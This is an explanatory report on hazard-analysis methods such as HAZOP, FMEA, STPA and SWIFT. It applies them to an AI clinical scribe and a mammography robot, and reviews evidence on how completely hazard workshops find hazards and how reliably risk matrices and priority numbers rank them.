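Multiplying the scores can produce odd priorities. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), a presentation from the science division of Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the conceptual example of a driverless vehicle in a factory. An attack on the vehicle's sensors, which could stop it from detecting a real obstacle, scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 8 for detection, giving a product of 160.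 A route-planning failure that causes erratic movements and longer journeys scores 7, 4 and 6, giving 168. A team working from the highest score down would address the route-planning failure before the sensor attack.

### STPA and the clinician's sign-off

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is based on the idea that accidents happen when the people, software and organizations in a system do not control one another adequately. The engineer Nancy Leveson proposed this idea in the early 2000s, and she and John Thomas later turned it into a method, which they set out in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). Leveson had software in mind, since a program can do exactly what its specification says and still contribute to an accident if the specification does not fit the situation.

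*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides STPA into four steps. The steps use terms that need defining, and *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts most of the definitions for AI.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is something a stakeholder cannot accept. For the scribe, one loss would be harm to a patient from wrong or missing treatment. A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. The two hazards that matter at sign-off are a patient record that lacks or misstates an important fact (H1) and a note in the wrong patient's record (H2).

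The analysts draw a *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what. A *controller* is a person, organization or program that can act on something else, and *feedback* is the information it gets back. The practice's managers control the clinician's working day through the appointment schedule and the rules for checking drafts. The clinician controls the patient record by approving or correcting drafts. The clinician's feedback is the draft, their own memory and, in some products, the transcript.

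To identify unsafe control actions, analysts ask whether each action in the diagram could cause a hazard if the controller does not take it, takes it when it is unsafe, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon.

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out possible causes to check, including missing or delayed feedback, conflicting instructions from two controllers, and a wrong *process model* (the controller's picture of what is going on).

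Applied to the clinician's sign-off, the third and fourth steps might give this:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Why a competent clinician might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The clinician leaves a correct draft unsigned, and the next doctor sees an incomplete record (H1). | Unsigned drafts disappear from the screen at the end of the session. |
| Given wrongly | The clinician approves a draft that omits an allergy (H1). | The last hundred drafts seemed complete. |
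| Wrong time or order | The clinician approves the draft after opening the next patient's record (H2). | The draft arrived late. |
| Wrong duration | The clinician stops checking after the first paragraph (H1). | The rules require a full check, but the schedule leaves no time for one. |

The last row needs some interpretation because approval is a single click with no duration. Analysts can mark the cell "not applicable" or, as here, treat checking as part of the action.

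The most interesting result is that a clinician who overlooks an omission usually gets no feedback about it. Every uneventful day makes the drafts seem more reliable, whether or not they are, so the clinician's process model can become inaccurate without anyone making an obvious mistake. The practice would have to create the missing feedback, since telling clinicians to be careful would not fix the problem. It could, for example, compare a few recordings with the signed notes each month and show clinicians what they missed, which would require keeping the recordings long enough to compare them.

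A HAZOP team might find the same problem if it made sign-off a node and asked enough questions about the deviation "NO check". But STPA has a separate step for finding reasons why a sensible person would act unsafely, while a HAZOP worksheet has only a "causes" column, where a tired team can write "human error".

### When nobody can state the intent

Qi and colleagues explain that HAZOP assumes a problem can arise only if something deviates from the intended design. This works well for a pump that should deliver 500 liters a minute, because the guide words MORE and LESS have clear meanings. A general-purpose chatbot that staff use for whatever they like has no such specification. If its intent is "give a helpful answer", a team has no clear way to define LATE, PART OF or OTHER THAN.

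Even the intent of the scribe's drafting step is open to interpretation, because two doctors could disagree about what counts as "every fact in the transcript that matters to the patient's care". Fox and colleagues ran into this problem when a more lenient instruction led their AI reviewer to confirm far more suspected errors.

The simplest reply is that a deployer can state the intent of the task, even if nobody can state the intent of the model. A practice knows what it wants from a draft note, for example. This seems right for a scribe, and it is a reason for organizations to approve AI systems one use at a time. It works less well once users find their own uses, such as asking for treatment advice in a product that accepts typed instructions. The team can include such a use as a deviation only if it thinks of it beforehand.

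Qi and colleagues tried another solution, analyzing the inside of the AI system as well. Their method, HILLS, divides a system that includes machine learning into three levels and runs a HAZOP on each. They demonstrated it on an underwater vehicle that uses cameras and an object-detection model to find its dock. At the system level, the guide word NO led the team to a scenario in which the sensor sends no data, so the vehicle takes no action and drifts erratically. The team could respond by adding a second sensor or a rule that the vehicle keeps its distance when uncertain.

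The system level also showed that the model might misclassify an object, but not why. The researchers therefore added a level for the model's development, with nodes such as data collection and labeling. They redefined some old guide words, so that LESS means too little data instead of too little water, and added new ones, such as PERTURBED for data that an attacker has altered. Combining WRONG with "label" identified wrong labels as a cause of low accuracy, and the remedies included checking the labels. The third level covers the layers of the neural network.

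The first two levels produced usable findings, but the third looks weaker. One entry is roughly that imprecise feature extraction leads to wrong outputs and that more layers might help, which adds little beyond the fact that the model may be wrong. Qi and colleagues suggest that a team can stop before the third level if it has already dealt with every hazard it found. A practice buying a scribe would have to stop after the first level anyway, because it has no access to the training data or the network. The supplier could analyze the other two levels and report the results in its safety case.

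Chambers kept the ordinary HAZOP worksheet and added guide words for AI, including MISINTERPRETATION, OVERCONFIDENCE and DRIFT. In an illustrative example, a factory vehicle misinterprets a reflective floor as open space, is overconfident about clearing an obstacle, and performs worse over time as the factory changes. HSE funded the presentation, but the content does not necessarily reflect the regulator's policy.

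Some of the new guide words may be unnecessary. A team could find the same deviation by applying OTHER THAN to the vehicle's view of the floor, though a more specific word may help people who know little about AI. For a scribe, OVERCONFIDENCE might prompt someone to ask whether a doctor's "it could be shingles" would appear in the note as "shingles". DRIFT covers slow change over months, which the usual words lack because EARLY and LATE refer to the timing of one event. Such a change could come from a supplier's update or from clinicians gradually ceasing to read the drafts. Chambers warns that reassessing the risks at fixed intervals, or after a trigger such as an update, can still miss some of these changes.

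A more radical change is to drop the designer's intent as the standard. EHAZOP, one of the X-HAZOP family of methods described by Menon and Rainer (2025) in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, compares the system with what its users expect. A typical question is "What if the robot had LESS autonomy than the user expects?" In a first workshop, five people with backgrounds in ethics, safety, architecture and narrative analysis applied it to Ari, an assistive robot with a touch screen. Using the word MORE, they identified a lack of privacy, addiction to the robot and the erosion of the user's confidence. Using OPPOSITE, they identified deception and a loss of trust. They ran out of time before trying every combination, but according to Menon and Rainer, two of the hazards, including the erosion of confidence, do not appear in the usual lists.

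Menon and Rainer's evidence comes from one workshop with five people, which is enough to show that the method can work, and that is all they claim. The participants thought they would have missed some of the hazards without the guide words, but no comparison group worked without them. They also found the discussion after the guide words more useful than the guide words themselves, so Menon and Rainer suggest that the facilitator switch to taking notes once the discussion gets going.

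The change of standard matters for the scribe. The product is meant to capture the whole conversation, so doing that is not a deviation from the design. But it may well be MORE than the patient expects, and a patient who realizes this halfway through a consultation may decide not to mention a drinking problem. A HAZOP based on the designer's intent would probably miss that hazard. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro also raise the possibility that doctors reason less well about a case when they no longer write the note. The same HAZOP could also miss this, because it could happen with a scribe that works perfectly.

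### Failures between working parts

Supporters of STPA argue more broadly that the older methods miss accidents in which every component works, because analysts take the system apart and examine the pieces separately. The *STPA Handbook* has an appendix on why this approach fails for complex, computer-based systems.

Suppose a doctor tells a patient to stop taking a blood-pressure drug. The scribe correctly records this in the note, and the doctor correctly approves the note. The scribe was never meant to change the patient's list of repeat prescriptions, but the doctor assumes that it has. The record system keeps issuing the drug, as it should, because nobody has canceled it. An FMEA of the scribe would find no failed component, and a test of the note would find no errors.

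Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three real AI systems to see whether it could find problems of this sort. The systems were a Dutch tool that would warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a tool that would adjust insulin doses for people with diabetes, and a group of image generators that artists use for storyboards. The researchers drew three control diagrams for each case, covering development as well as use.

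In the sepsis case, drawing the diagram led the researchers to ask whether the hospital requires doctors to respond to the alarm or lets them ignore it, a question that testing the algorithm would not raise. If a response is required, the software in effect controls the doctor. The researchers also traced a possible misdiagnosis to a doctor who does not understand why the alarm went off and orders the wrong test. In the image-generator case, they traced a poor safety filter to an analyst who had no time to review the data before the launch date. They also found that the people who built the model had no way to send feedback to the people who had collected the data.

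These hazards are plausible, and several are ones that benchmarks don't measure. But the study shows only that researchers using STPA can come up with them. The researchers did not try another method on the same systems or check whether the failures later occurred. For the sepsis system, they worked mainly from a published article and a preliminary meeting with a developer. STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback, which they acknowledge fits some human relationships badly, including shared decisions. That could be a problem in a practice where a doctor and a nurse care for a patient together.

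*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to the most advanced AI systems, starting from a published outline of a safety case for an AI system that works inside an AI company. The analysis identified technical, human and organizational causes of failure that the outline had not made explicit. The comparison favored STPA because, as Mylius notes, the outline was never meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also concedes that another systematic method might have led to similar results. This leaves the more modest but still useful claim that going through every control action in four ways is better than asking some experts what worries them, which is roughly what AI companies described in their safety frameworks at the time.

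A HAZOP can also cover the flows of data between components. Qi and colleagues include these flows in their diagrams, and other researchers have developed versions of HAZOP that concentrate on them. In the blood-pressure example, a team that had drawn an arrow from the note to the prescription list would find the problem as soon as it applied the guide word NO to that arrow. However, the team might not draw the arrow, because the note and the list are not connected. An STPA team could make the same omission. With either method, the team examines only the diagram it has drawn, so the result depends heavily on whether someone in the room knows how prescriptions actually get canceled.

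### A robot for breast screening

In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of method to MammoBot, a two-armed robot under development at the University of York. The robot is meant to hold patients with little upper-body strength in position during a breast X-ray, when radiation prevents staff from doing so.

The researchers first worked out the procedure with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with limited mobility. They drew it as eight steps, from starting up the robot to releasing the patient, and wrote 19 requirements for the system. They then applied SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems that follows the flow of information. It has five guide words:

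- OMISSION: the robot does not act when it should.
- COMMISSION: it acts when it should not.
- EARLY: it acts too soon.
- LATE: it acts too late.
- VALUE: it acts on, or produces, a wrong quantity, such as too much force.

The team skipped guide words that added nothing. For example, for a yes-or-no decision, EARLY and LATE usually amount to a wrong or missing answer. Most of the problems the team found using SHARD were timing problems, such as the arms moving before the system had confirmed the patient's posture, and wrong values from poor calibration or settings.

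The researchers next used STPA to list separately what the radiographer and the patient might do wrong. A radiographer might approve a movement without looking at the safety margins or trigger the X-ray before the patient was stable. A patient might move too soon or fail to say that something hurt. The team also listed seven errors that could happen at any step, including misreading the robot's status and trusting the robot too much.

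As a result, the researchers tightened all 19 requirements and added eight, recording which method led to each change. Of the 27 new or revised requirements, 13 came from SHARD alone, seven from STPA alone and seven from both. Those from STPA alone are mainly about communication. For example, the robot must show when its reading of the patient's posture is still provisional, and it must be clear at each stage whether the robot or the radiographer decides when to continue. SHARD alone led to rules such as a minimum pause after the patient changes position.

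Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that some hazards would probably have stayed hidden if they had used only one of the methods. The count seems to support this, but they had divided the work in advance, applying STPA only to human actions and leaving out the technical faults that SHARD had already found. A full STPA would also have covered the robot's control software, and a SHARD team that knew no other analysis was coming might have spent longer on the radiographer. The study is good evidence that combining the methods produces specific, checkable requirements, but it can't show how much either method would have missed alone. To measure that, two separate teams would have had to analyze the same robot.

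MammoBot was also still a prototype, and the analysis relies on a model of the procedure and on expert opinion. The researchers regard the requirements as a starting point for testing, not as proof of safety. A practice with a scribe has an advantage because it can watch a trial and correct its diagram before the workshop.

### Time and training

The choice between methods also depends on who is available to use them. Qi and colleagues, citing earlier work, consider HAZOP easier to carry out and explain than STPA. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who worked on or taught the engineering of complex systems. One consultant described a client that struggled to train and support its staff in STPA. Others said such methods were too slow for constantly changing software, and that a new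 review was due as soon as the last one ended. Teams also found it hard to divide an AI system into components, which is a particular problem for HAZOP and FMEA.

The researchers approached 37 people but conducted only eight interviews. Some of those approached may have been reluctant to discuss risks that could expose their employers to liability. The participants mostly talked about building AI systems. An organization that only uses an AI system has fewer parts to analyze, but it still has to reopen the worksheet when the supplier changes the product.

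Mylius replies that STPA need not be slow, because a team can start with the losses it cares about most. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an existing service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. That may be little staff time for Google, but few medical practices employ a safety engineer or could spare two people for five months.

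A small deployer could sensibly borrow parts of each method. The staff could use SWIFT to cover the scribe's whole workflow in an afternoon, then apply guide words to the drafting step and the four STPA questions to the sign-off, where a missed error does the most damage. This needs the right people but no special software. One person interviewed by Martelaro and colleagues described a team that usually left a designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". The same rule would exclude a practice's receptionist, who may be the only person who knows what happens to a letter after the doctor has signed it.

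## How many hazards workshops find and how reliably they rate them

A medical practice that holds a hazard workshop on its scribe gets a list of hazards but can't tell from it what is missing. The share of a system's real hazards that an exercise finds is its *coverage*. Nobody can measure coverage directly, since that would take a complete list of hazards. Researchers have instead run two workshops on the same work and compared the results, or checked whether earlier analyses had mentioned the causes of accidents. The small studies in healthcare suggest that one workshop finds perhaps a third of the hazards within its scope. Some engineering teams have found a much larger share, with far more time. Teams also disagree about how serious the hazards are, so a practice can easily put its effort into the wrong ones.

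### Two workshops at one clinic

For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran two workshops at a service in north London where pharmacists monitor patients on warfarin. The drug prevents blood clots, but its dose has to be adjusted according to regular blood tests. Five people used SWIFT, and five others used a version of FMEA adapted for healthcare. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer, none of whom had used such a method before. Both groups had the same experienced facilitators and worked through the same diagram of the service's tasks. The sessions took place on the same day so that the groups couldn't compare notes.

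The SWIFT group listed 61 risks in two hours, while the FMEA group listed 72 in six hours, including half an hour for lunch. The SWIFT group listed more risks per hour, but the FMEA group also spent time rating its risks and choosing which to analyze further.

Two researchers compared the lists separately and at first agreed only moderately about which risks matched. It was hard to judge, for example, whether the SWIFT group's "Unaware of patient transport needs" matched the FMEA group's broader entry about special requirements. The researchers added a category for partial matches and settled their differences by discussion. Of the 61 SWIFT risks, 17 had a full match on the FMEA list and 11 had a partial one. Of the 72 FMEA risks, 16 had a full match on the SWIFT list and 14 had a partial one. The counts differ because a single entry on one list sometimes corresponded to two on the other.

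The groups agreed no better on the most serious risks. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it wanted to analyze further. None of them fully matched a risk on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including writing down the wrong dose and failing to make sure that the patient understood a new dose. Two of the three risks that the SWIFT group considered especially important were also on the FMEA list, but the FMEA group had not rated them as high. A manager deciding which risks to fix first would probably have chosen different ones depending on which group's report they read.

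Potts and colleagues also had the results of the service's earlier safety work, which included incident investigations, staff interviews and the minutes of its governance board. This work had identified communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a central problem, but both workshops largely missed it. The FMEA group raised patients' understanding of their treatment but set it aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the service takes blood samples. They also didn't mention that the electronic record might differ from the paper record that each patient carries.

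Potts and colleagues attribute much of this to the diagram, which covered only the steps the service controlled. They recommend recording issues that seem out of scope and reviewing them regularly, in case the scope needs to change. A practice could make the same mistake with a scribe if its diagram stopped when the note enters the patient record, because the exercise would then leave out the hospital that acts on the letter.

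The participants liked the workshops, and nine of the ten wanted more time. It is less clear whether SWIFT taught its participants anything. According to the study's text, only the FMEA participants thought they had identified new hazards, but in its table of answers all five SWIFT participants said that they had.

The study had only one group for each method, so it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the people or the extra hours. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared two teams that used the same method on the same process, which was prescribing, giving and monitoring two antibiotics at two hospitals in one English NHS trust. The teams drew similar diagrams and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 failures were on both lists. So the disagreement at the warfarin service might well have been as large if both groups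 had used FMEA.

*The evaluation of methods for the prospective patient safety hazard analysis* (2009), a Cranfield University thesis on oxygen therapy in hospital wards, found that FMEA and fault trees, which are diagrams that branch backward from a failure to its possible causes, covered more of the system than HAZOP did. HAZOP also needed the most adjustment before it could be used on a ward. These differences give a little more reason to care about the choice of method. The analysis produced a thorough list of 186 hazards, but the list was a poor guide to what to fix first because almost all of them could lead to death, especially in combination.

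### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two lists of hazards can be used to estimate how many hazards both lists missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have tags, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

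For hazards, let N be the unknown total, n1 and n2 the lengths of the two lists, and m the number of hazards on both. The first workshop found the fraction n1/N of all hazards. If the second workshop was equally likely to find a hazard whether or not the first had found it, about the same fraction of the second list should also be on the first. That fraction is m/n2. Setting m/n2 equal to n1/N and rearranging gives:

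N = n1 × n2 / m

At the warfarin service, fewer than half of the SWIFT risks had even a partial match, so m is at most 30 and N is at least 61 × 72 / 30, or about 146. The two workshops listed 61 + 72 − 30 = 103 different hazards, so together they found at most about 70% of N. This estimate is generous because it counts every partial match as a full one. The table shows the results under stricter counting and uses the average where the two lists give different match counts.

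| What counts as a match | m | Estimated total | Found by SWIFT | Found by FMEA | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full and partial matches | 30 | 146 | 42% | 49% | 70% |
| Partial matches count as half | 22.75 | 193 | 32% | 37% | 57% |
| Full matches only | 16.5 | 266 | 23% | 27% | 44% |

Potts and colleagues got 190 by counting partial matches as half and using a slightly different formula. The results for the two antibiotic teams are similar. Each team listed 50 failures, and 17 were on both lists, which suggests a total of 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147. By that estimate, each team found 34% of the failures and the two together found 56%.

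These figures are less exact than they look, because some hazards are much easier to see than others and both teams will tend to find the easy ones. This increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Suppose a system has 50 obvious hazards, each with an 80% chance of appearing on a team's list, and 150 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each team finds 40 obvious hazards and 15 obscure ones, for a list of 55. About 33.5 hazards appear on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 90 when the true total is 200.

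Similar teams cause the same error. At the warfarin service, both groups had the same mix of jobs, the same diagram and the same facilitators, who might have carried ideas from the morning session to the afternoon one. All of this would lower the estimate. The estimate also leaves out any hazard that neither group could have seen, such as one outside the diagram.

The formula can also overestimate the total number of hazards when two teams spend their time on different parts of the work and so overlap less than chance would predict. The warfarin study shows signs of this. The SWIFT group listed 16 risks for obtaining the list of patients and 5 for scheduling appointments, while the FMEA group listed 8 and 13. Still, a practice would be unwise to assume its list is more complete than the formula suggests, since the hazards that nobody can easily see are the ones it most needs to know about.

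A British defense project produced a far better result. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, compared the hazard logs of two contractors competing to supply the same military equipment. Midway through the assessment, the logs for the basic system had 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common, which implies a total of about 68. By the end they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common, which implies a total of about 47 and means that each contractor had found more than 85% of them.

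The contractors had advantages that a medical practice lacks. Both employed dedicated safety engineers, and each spent about 350 hours on hazard lists and related safety documents. They also worked to the same safety standard and used checklists along with HAZOP, which would lead them to the same familiar hazards and inflate the estimate. Some entries, such as "Human error", were broad enough to match easily. Even so, one log initially had no counterpart for the other's "Exposure to excessive vibration", and one of the logs omitted inadequate ventilation. The improvement over the assessment is encouraging, but part of it may have arisen because a different auditor made the second comparison and matched entries more leniently.

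### How many people to invite

A related formula gives a rough idea of how many people a workshop needs. If each participant has a probability p of noticing a particular hazard, the chance that one person misses it is 1 − p. The chance that all n participants miss it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, provided they notice things independently. The chance that at least one of them notices it is therefore:

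1 − (1 − p)^n

If each participant has a 31% chance of finding a hazard, five participants have an 84% chance of finding it. The 31% comes from software testing, where Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer reported in 1993 that one test user revealed, on average, about that share of the usability problems in the projects they studied. Their finding is the basis of the popular advice that five users are enough for a usability test.

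The advice fails for hazards that are hard to notice. If each participant has a 5% chance of noticing a hazard, five people have only a 23% chance of finding it, and it takes 37 people to reach 85%. Averaging across hazards hides this problem. Suppose each participant has a 57% chance of noticing each hazard in one half of the set and a 5% chance for each hazard in the other half. The average is still 31%, but five people will find nearly all of the first half and less than a quarter of the second. That is about 61% overall, compared with 84% if every hazard had a 31% chance of being noticed.

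Groups of the same size also vary in how many problems they find. Laura Faulkner (2003) drew random groups of five from 60 people who had tested a piece of software. The groups found 85% of the known problems on average, but the worst group found only 55%.

The warfarin workshops suggest that hazards in a clinical service are harder to notice than faults in a screen layout. If five people found about 35% of the hazards, each person had about an 8% chance of noticing a typical hazard, according to the formula. On the same assumptions, the service would have needed five workshops (25 people) to find 85% of the hazards. That is probably optimistic because later workshops would keep finding the same easy hazards. The formula also assumes that people mention every hazard they notice, but they may be reluctant to do so in front of a senior colleague.

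Few practices can spare 25 people, but they can choose whom to invite. The formula treats participants as interchangeable, but they know different things. If only the receptionist knows what happens to a letter after sign-off, p for a hazard at that step is close to zero for every doctor, and inviting a tenth doctor would hardly help to find it.

### Preparing a list beforehand

One well-prepared person can list more hazards than a team. Kobo-Greenhut, Sharlin and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic prediction of failure modes in healthcare*, studied how staff identified patients for X-rays and scans in the emergency department of an Israeli hospital. A seven-person FMEA team found 15 hazards. A quality engineer working from a checklist predicted 32, including all 15 of the team's. At each step of the process, the engineer used the checklist to consider whether someone could do too much, do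 too little, carry out the right idea wrongly or act on a wrong idea. The engineer's analysis took 21 working hours, including the time others spent checking it, compared with 63 for the team's.

The team missed 5 of the 12 hazards with a high-risk rating. However, the researchers were testing their own method, and two members of the FMEA team also judged whether the engineer's hazards were realistic, when it is easy to approve a hazard that sounds plausible. Reported identification errors fell from 36 to 20 in the year after the hospital began to carry out the recommendations, but there was no comparison group, and the study doesn't show which method was responsible for the drop.

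The study also shows a weakness of capture-recapture. Its numbers give an estimate of 15 × 32 / 15 = 32 hazards, which would mean the engineer had found every one. Caseley and colleagues warn that when one list contains all of another, the longer list may be complete, or the shorter one may contain only hazards that are easy to find.

MacGregor's *Results Matter* reports similar results from the oil and gas industry. MacGregor promotes a method in which a facilitator follows the flow of the process before the meeting, imagines each component failing and enters the causes in the worksheet. At a heavy-oil facility, an earlier HAZOP team that started from an empty worksheet had listed 63% as many distinct causes as the prepared worksheet contained. At a gas well, the figure was 56%.

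At the oil facility, the HAZOP team kept pace for the first two parts of the plant but listed only 39% and 20% as many causes for the last two. MacGregor suspects the team was tired or short of time. The gas-well team did best on the last part, so tiredness can't be the whole explanation. A practice might still start the session with the steps it worries about most.

The HAZOP teams also found problems that were missing from the prepared worksheets, such as where equipment stood and how it needed to be maintained. Almost all of these could have come only from people who operated or maintained the plant. One team listed forest fires and hailstorms, which MacGregor says people usually know about from working in the area.

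For the scribe, this suggests having someone who knows the method go through the workflow beforehand and write down the routine failures, such as a lost connection or a missing draft. The staff could then spend the meeting on what only they know. As with a SWIFT checklist, the facilitator should probably keep the prepared list out of sight until the staff have written their own.

### Hazards that surfaced as accidents

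Accidents and incidents give some indication of whether the hazards that teams missed were important, which disagreements between their lists can't show. Shebl and colleagues searched three years of incident reports at the trust where the two antibiotic teams had worked and found 22 relevant ones. Thirteen (59%) were of a type that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, two involved prescribing the drug by the wrong route and seven involved doses that patients never received.

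Neither team listed missed doses, the failure that staff reported most often. Perhaps they seemed too ordinary to be a hazard, and people may also find it harder to picture something not happening. Omissions are the most common error in scribe notes too, so a team discussing a scribe should ask about them explicitly. Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 other professionals to comment on the teams' work. Only three replied, but one noticed that the teams had left out checking for allergies.

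Suokas and Pyy, in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, tested HAZOP and three other methods against 51 descriptions of incidents at seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. Caseley and colleagues report that HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards in accident reports in Suokas's research. They also report that it identified 89% of the hazards that the methods combined had found and that HAZOP is designed to look for. The second figure is higher partly because it leaves out hazards that HAZOP isn't designed to find. In one of the case studies, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

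Reviews of American chemical accidents are more critical. MacGregor summarizes a review by Kaszniak of 21 major accidents between 1998 and 2008, which together killed 39 people and injured 282. The most common fault in the hazard analyses was failure to identify a credible cause. Kaszniak's *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009) blames misapplied techniques for leaving hazards "either undetected or unappreciated". Baybutt (2016), in *Process Safety Incidents*, reviewed 80 accidents, most of them investigated by the US Chemical Safety Board, and found deficiencies in every case where the company had done a hazard analysis. Teams had failed to identify the incident that later happened, or had relied on safeguards that were too general.

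The reviews found deficient analyses in every case, but they covered only plants that had accidents. When a HAZOP finds a hazard and gets it removed, there is no accident to investigate. It is also easy to call an analysis deficient after learning what failed. These reviews show that analyses can miss fatal hazards, but not how often they do.

In a newer review, *From Reports to Insights*, Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues (2026) classified 81 American incidents from 2020 to 2025 and never found hazard analysis to be the primary factor. The condition of the equipment was primary in 22 incidents, and human and organizational factors in 19. But they defined the primary factor as the one that led directly to the incident, so a workshop held years earlier was unlikely to qualify. They also worked from short summaries of incidents that the Chemical Safety Board had decided not to investigate fully.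 The review is a reminder that companies have accidents from hazards they already know about, such as corroded pipes, but it doesn't show that their workshops had found every hazard.

An entire profession can overlook a hazard. In December 2005, a storage tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in England, and the fuel formed a large flammable cloud that exploded. According to *A typical major hazard scenarios and their inclusion in risk analysis*, a standard safety assessment before that day would have given a large pool fire as the worst credible outcome. A second workshop with similar experts would not have helped, because they would have shared the same assumption. A capture-recapture estimate would have been reassuring, because both teams would have listed the pool fire and missed the explosion.

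Practitioners dispute how common such misses are. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of HAZOPs, maintains that a good HAZOP finds nearly all major accident scenarios beforehand. Its conditions for a good one include a fully competent leader, expert members from the unit under review, up-to-date drawings and a separate analysis of startup, shutdown and maintenance. The consultancy has an obvious interest in the claim, though the high overlap between the two defense contractors gives it some support. A practice installing its first scribe would meet few of these conditions. Nobody there has years of experience with the product, and staff may know least about it in the first week of use, which is the equivalent of startup.

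### Disagreement over ratings

After listing the hazards, most teams rate them to decide which to deal with first. The two defense contractors had 35 hazards in common at the end of their assessment and gave the same severity to 23 of them (66%). They were one grade apart on seven and two grades apart on three. For the other two, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Caseley and colleagues could explain many of the discrepancies by differences in design, such as one contractor's equipment containing more toxic material. Design differences could not explain disagreements between doctors at a medical practice who rated the same product.

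The two antibiotic teams gave markedly different scores to the failures both had identified, and Shebl and colleagues found little relationship between the teams' probability scores and the number of incident reports. The teams expected most of the failures to recur at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents usually expected them to recur about once a year. The teams also expected much worse injuries than those in the incident reports, where every case had caused minor harm or none.

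The reports are not a neutral standard for judging whether the teams exaggerated, partly because staff don't report every incident. Someone who reports a harmless mistake also rates the outcome that occurred, while workshop teams rate what might have occurred. Overdosing is still dangerous even if a hundred overdoses happen to cause no harm. The scores and the reports therefore measure different things, and a practice shouldn't treat either as a failure rate.

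The way a team combines its members' opinions also affects the result. Potts and colleagues cite an experiment in which severity ratings agreed by discussion differed from the average of the same people's individual ratings. If one doctor rates a missing allergy at 9 and another at 3, an average of 6 hides their disagreement. The reason for the disagreement is more useful than the average, because one doctor may know, for example, that the pharmacy checks allergies separately.

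### Products and colored grids

Many FMEA teams make the problem worse by multiplying the ratings into a risk priority number. The three scores are ranks, usually from 1 to 10, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues, drawing on an earlier critique, explain the errors that result from multiplying ranks as if they were quantities.

Multiplying the three scores can produce only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, and very different hazards can share one. A failure with scores of 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection gets 192, as does a rarer but far more harmful one with scores of 8, 3 and 8. If the team then raises each severity score by one point, the milder failure rises to 256 and the more harmful one only to 216, so the milder failure ranks well ahead.

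Many organizations use a *risk matrix* instead, a grid of likelihood against severity. The color of each cell sets the priority. The FMEA group at the warfarin service used one in which a rare failure with moderate effects was yellow and a likely failure with catastrophic effects was red. A matrix avoids the false precision of multiplied scores, but it has serious faults, which Louis Anthony Cox analyzed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008).

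Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The others land in cells of the same color, or in cells so wide that the true order could go either way. The matrix can also reverse the order. Suppose a practice calls a failure "frequent" if it happens more than 50 times a year and "severe" if it costs a patient more than five days of illness. A failure that is both counts as high risk, one that is either counts as medium, and one that is neither counts as low. Here are two invented failures of a scribe:

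| Failure | Times a year | Days of illness each time | Total days | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The note garbles a follow-up date. | 65 | 1 | 65 | Medium |
| The note omits a change of dose. | 40 | 3.5 | 140 | Low |

The failure with the lower rating does more than twice as much harm. Cox showed that such misrankings are most likely when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. A matrix can then be "worse than useless", meaning a manager would do better to choose at random. Errors in scribe notes may well follow that pattern, since invented statements were rarer than omissions in the tests with actors but more often dangerous.

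A risk matrix can still separate a trivial hazard from a grave one, and filling it in gets people talking, but ratings in the middle of the grid are unreliable. Writing down a frequency ("about once a week") and a consequence ("the patient might take the wrong dose for a month") takes hardly longer than choosing a color, and someone can later check whether the estimate was right.

### Missing branches

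People also tend to overestimate how complete a list is. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed participants a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, fuel system, ignition and so on, and a last one for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of 1,000 failures belonged to each branch. Others saw the same diagram without several main branches, so the failures from those branches should have moved to "all other problems".

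Most people who saw a shortened version of the diagram didn't notice how much was missing. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of the failures under "all other problems". In one of the shortened versions, that figure should have risen to about 47%, but participants put it at 14%. Experienced car mechanics didn't notice how much was missing either.

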